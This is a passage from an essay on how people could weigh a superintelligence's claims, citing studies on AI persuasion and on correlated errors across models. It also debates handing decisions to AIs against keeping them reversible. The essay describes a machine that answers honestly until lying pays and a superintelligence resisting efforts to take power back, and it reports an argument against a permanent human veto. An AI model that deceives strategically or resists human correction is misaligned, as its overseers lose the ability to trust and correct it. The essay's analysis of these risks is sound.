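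Given such assumptions, some evidence could still count for or against Metzinger's diagnosis. Suppose people read accurate descriptions of many lives without knowing whose they were, and judged that it would have been better if some of those lives had never started. If people changed that judgment about a life on learning it was their own, that would look like existence bias by their own standards, although some might defend the change as a reasonable attachment to their own lives. If their answers stayed the same, the machine would have to argue that they were wrong about which lives are worth starting, and more facts about their biases wouldn't help it do that.

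## Telling an insight from an error

Suppose doctors have prescribed a blood-pressure drug for decades because they believe it lengthens lives, and a superintelligence says it shortens them. The superintelligence may have noticed something the doctors missed, or it may have made a mistake, perhaps one that no doctor would make. Or it may know that the drug works and want people to stop taking it for some other reason. Its announcement and the doctors' objections could read the same in all three cases.

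The best evidence would be a proof or prediction that people can check. The machine's record on similar questions is next best, then an argument people can follow, then agreement with other systems. This ranking is rough, because an argument is as good as a proof if people can check every step, and a record of ten questions is very weak evidence. For moral claims like the one Metzinger's machine makes, usually only arguments and agreement with other systems are available.

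### Predictions and track records

Researchers could test the claim about the drug with a trial. Suppose doctors give the claim a 1% chance, and the machine predicts a result that is almost certain if the claim is true but would happen only once in a thousand trials if it is false. If that result occurs, the odds move from 99 to 1 against the claim to about 10 to 1 in favour, a probability of 91%. The doctors don't have to understand how the machine reached its conclusion, or trust its motives. Similarly, people can rely on a valid proof from a dishonest system, provided that it proves the statement they asked about.

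A prediction is evidence of insight only if it is specific, it comes before the result, and the machine can't cause the result itself. For example, a machine that predicts a bank's collapse could cause it by starting a rumour.

A track record is weaker evidence because the new question may differ from the old ones, and it is also easy to misread. Suppose the machine is right on 95% of yes-or-no medical questions, doctors are right on 90%, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, they will disagree on about 140, and the machine will be right on 95 of those. So a machine with a 95% record is right only 68% of the time when it contradicts the doctors. Its record on past disagreements would be much more informative than its overall score.

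A track record also gives little protection against a machine with an aim other than giving true answers. If the machine wanted people to rely on it, it would have reason to answer honestly until a lie served its purpose. Until then, its record would look the same as an honest machine's.

### Arguments and persuasion

If doctors can't wait for a trial, they could ask the machine for its reasons. It might say that the drug slowly damages the kidneys and explain how. They could check each step against what they know, at their own pace, and ask a rival system to look for errors. But the machine would choose what to tell them, and it could leave out a study that contradicted its conclusion.

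Doctors might also find the argument convincing without having checked it. Their conviction is evidence only to the extent that the machine would have been less likely to convince them if it were wrong. Suppose it could convince 90% of people of a true claim and 80% of people of a false one. Someone who started at even odds and was convinced should then be only about 53% confident that the claim is true.

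Current systems are already very persuasive, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether the persuader was an AI or a human. The researchers compared the change in these participants' ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

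The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI systems by 4.6 points more than that. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, an AI and professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

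The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how much people changed their views than the number of accurate claims. People also seemed largely unable to spot the false ones. How strongly they felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

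The experts in this study did the persuading and their audience was ordinary online participants, so the study doesn't show that an AI could talk specialists out of a view in their own field. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0). When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so the doctors have good reason to ask for the argument in writing and come back to it after a few months, if they can wait.

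### Five systems that agree

The doctors might also consult four other systems. Suppose the doctors start from even odds, each of the five systems is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and all five say the drug is harmful. If the systems' errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 0.328, and that all five are wrong is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. The odds are therefore 1,024 to 1 that the drug is harmful, a probability of 99.9%. If the systems are copies of each other, the other four add no evidence, and the probability is 80%.

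The doctors may not know which is the case. If they think there is a one-in-two chance that the systems are copies, the calculation is:

- chance that all five are right = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.328 = 0.564
- chance that all five are wrong = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.00032 = 0.100
- probability that the answer is right = 0.564 ÷ (0.564 + 0.100) = about 85%

This is lower than the 90% that splitting the difference would give. Copies always agree, whereas five independent systems agree on only about a third of questions, so unanimity raises the chance that they are copies from 50% to 75%. Consulting more systems doesn't help, because if fifty agreed, the doctors could be almost certain they were copies, and the probability would fall back to 80%.

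Doctors with decades of experience wouldn't start from even odds, either, so the last column of the table assumes they initially give the machines' answer a 5% chance of being right.

| The five systems are | Starting from even odds | Starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99.9% | 98% |
| As likely to be copies as independent | 85% | 23% |
| Copies | 80% | 17% |

Whether the doctors should give way therefore depends almost entirely on how independent the systems' errors are.

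### How often models make the same mistake

Different language models share many of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

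On questions about Colombian law, models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5% of the time. But at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. A group of models can therefore be a good source of possible answers even when the majority is a poor guide to the correct one.

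One way to measure the problem is to ask how many independent systems a group is worth. If n systems have errors with an average correlation of ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones, the answer is roughly

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise this number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors had been independent.

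Stronger models may be more likely to share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses to a prompt. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, two models that are each wrong on 8% of questions would both be wrong on about 5% of them, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. Top models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company did.

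The cause is unclear. Some of the shared errors might be mistakes in the answer key, since three strong models whose answers all differ from the official one may be right. Somebody would have to recheck the questions to find out, and the doctors are in much the same position.

Weaker models made quite different mistakes from the strongest ones. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six strong ones, the group went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But a more independent group isn't always more accurate. A majority vote of all eleven models was 91.5% accurate, slightly below the 93.3% for a vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok.

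Asking one system repeatedly is no substitute for asking several. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to the same question. When GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, gave the same answer to a graduate-level science question at least 40 times out of 50, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Across all the models and tests, agreement was only weak evidence that an answer was right.

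Bentham's Bulldog proposes looking for agreement between very different ways of building AI philosophers, such as the escalating ladder and Shulman's competition. This is better than counting how many similar systems agree, because different methods could fail in different ways. But if both methods started with models trained on the same human writing, they could still share a mistake from that writing.

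### What shared representations show

Models may share errors partly because they come to represent the world in similar ways. A neural network represents each word or picture as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for items it treats as similar. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) suggest that networks with different training are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They found that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances between items' lists become more similar across the two kinds of model, although one learns from pictures and the other from text.

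Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) dispute how far this convergence goes. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they point out that some similarity scores rise with network size even when two networks have nothing in common. Larger networks often use longer lists of numbers, which inflates the scores. They also tend to have more layers, so researchers who report only the best match between layers are more likely to find a good one by luck.

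To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that, for example, pictures no longer matched their captions, and measured the similarity that remained by chance. After the correction, most of the agreement about the overall layout disappeared, but the networks still agreed about which items were close neighbours. Two networks might both place violins near cellos, for instance, but disagree on how far music is from cooking. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the way Gröger's team corrected for the choice of layers could itself have removed the overall agreement, so they consider the question open.

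Even complete convergence wouldn't show that the models were right. *Reality and Practice* accepts that representations are converging, but argues that the mathematics shows only that they converge on which things occur together in the data. Dolphins and sharks appear in similar photographs and similar sentences, so two models might both place them close together, even though dolphins are mammals and sharks are fish.

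Machines that represent the world in the same way can still reach different conclusions, just as two doctors with the same concepts can disagree about a drug. Even when the machines agree, they can share a false belief. If a model trained on pictures and one trained on text organise things in the same way, that is some evidence that they have learned more than the quirks of human writing. But pictures can't show which of two populations is better, so the hypothesis gives little reason to trust machines that agree about ethics.

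### The case for handing decisions over

Bentham's Bulldog thinks that people should eventually let well-tested, morally reflective AIs make most high-stakes decisions. Such AIs would revise their values in response to good arguments. He expects them to be more virtuous than people because developers can aim for virtue, which evolution didn't do. He also expects them to be more competent, and fast enough to cope if technology changes too quickly for people to keep up.

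His moral argument starts from history. Nearly every past society did things that now seem monstrous, so ours probably does too. For example, we may be ignoring the suffering of wild animals. In the future, people may also ignore the suffering of conscious computer programs, which could vastly outnumber humans.

One compromise is for AIs to advise and people to decide. Bentham's Bulldog wants a period like this before any handover, but he doesn't think it should be permanent, because people would tend to reject the advice they most needed, just as many who conclude that eating meat is wrong go on eating it. He compares giving people a veto over a wiser machine to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

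He sets other conditions besides the tests for scheming, practical competence and philosophical aptitude. The AIs would need stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and they would need to be far more intelligent than people before they took over most decisions. To prevent any company from using its AI to seize power, governments could require the leading systems from several companies to agree on a plan. This would guard against one company's private interests as long as the systems didn't collude, but it would do less to prevent mistakes, because the top models from different companies share many errors.

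### The case for keeping decisions reversible

Carlsen and the beginner both want to win, but a machine may have different goals from people, and a veto also protects them in that case. The chess comparison also leaves out the size of the possible loss, since a chess player can lose only the game. Suppose a machine proposes a plan with a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of losing 1,000. The plan will probably succeed, but people should refuse it because its expected value is −10. If a more reliable machine cut the chance of failure to 5%, the expected value would be 45. If people could instead undo the original plan after losing only 20, the expected value would be 88, so in this example being able to reverse a mistake helps more than halving the chance of making one.

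This is also a reason for people to keep making the decisions for now. They can hand power to machines later, but they may not be able to take it back from a superintelligence that resists. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't think the difference is so clear, since people have kept harmful institutions in place for very long periods. He suggests a legal process, similar to a constitutional convention, through which people could take back control, and wants developers to train AIs to be wary of making any values permanent.

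But a legal process works only if the machines respect it, and people would be unsure whether they would. Voters can remove a bad representative, and even a dictator eventually dies and needs other people to carry out orders. A superintelligence might never die and might not need people to carry out its orders.

Some people also think they have a right to a say in how they live, even if somebody else would decide better. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that this outweighs the stakes, and notes that we already elect representatives and don't let children vote. He proposes a compromise in which people keep control of the solar system and AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe. This would let people keep most of what they care about, but they would have no say in by far the largest decisions.

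He considers how people could tell whether a machine had found a moral truth or only a view it endorsed. He suggests asking the machine, once they have established that it is good at philosophy. This method depends entirely on the test of its philosophical ability, which has no checkable answers.

It seems sensible to start by handing a superintelligence the decisions whose results people can see quickly and undo, and to leave until last the permanent ones whose merits nobody can check. If people are wrong about animals or digital minds, though, every year of delay could mean enormous suffering, and in an emergency human approval might come too late. But people who delay can change course when better evidence arrives, which they may be unable to do once they have given up the power to correct mistakes.

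### Options people have no concepts for

Human control works best if people understand what they are approving. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that a superintelligence would probably have options that nobody has thought of and that our concepts hardly fit. No one can give an example of such an option, so he imagines that ants have somehow got humans to do what ants want, and writes memoirs from the humans' point of view.

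In one memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. When a fungus starts killing the colonies, they do nothing, because ants have no concept of infectious disease and never asked for help with it. In another, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on huge farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them. The ants couldn't understand an anteater farm even if somebody tried to explain it. In a third, the humans may take only actions that ants would recognise. They can lead infected ants away, but they can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

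A human veto could have the same problem. The ants would have to approve things they didn't understand to get the antifungal, but then they couldn't tell it from the anteater farm in advance.

Asking what the ants would want if they knew more is not enough either. In a later memoir, a council of humans tries to work this out and decides to accelerate some ants to nearly the speed of light, so that those ants can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts there is any fact about what ants would want in such a case. Value extrapolation for people could have the same problem if a machine's options were strange enough.

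Comparing people to ants may exaggerate the gap between us and AI. Conitzer assumes that AI will be to us as we are to ants, but suspects that many people who work on controlling AI have something less extreme in mind. Unlike ants, people can use language and mathematics to learn a strange idea in small steps, and they can test things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

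But a test measures only what somebody thought to measure. If the ants had judged the humans by the number of dead anteaters, they would have considered the farms a great success.
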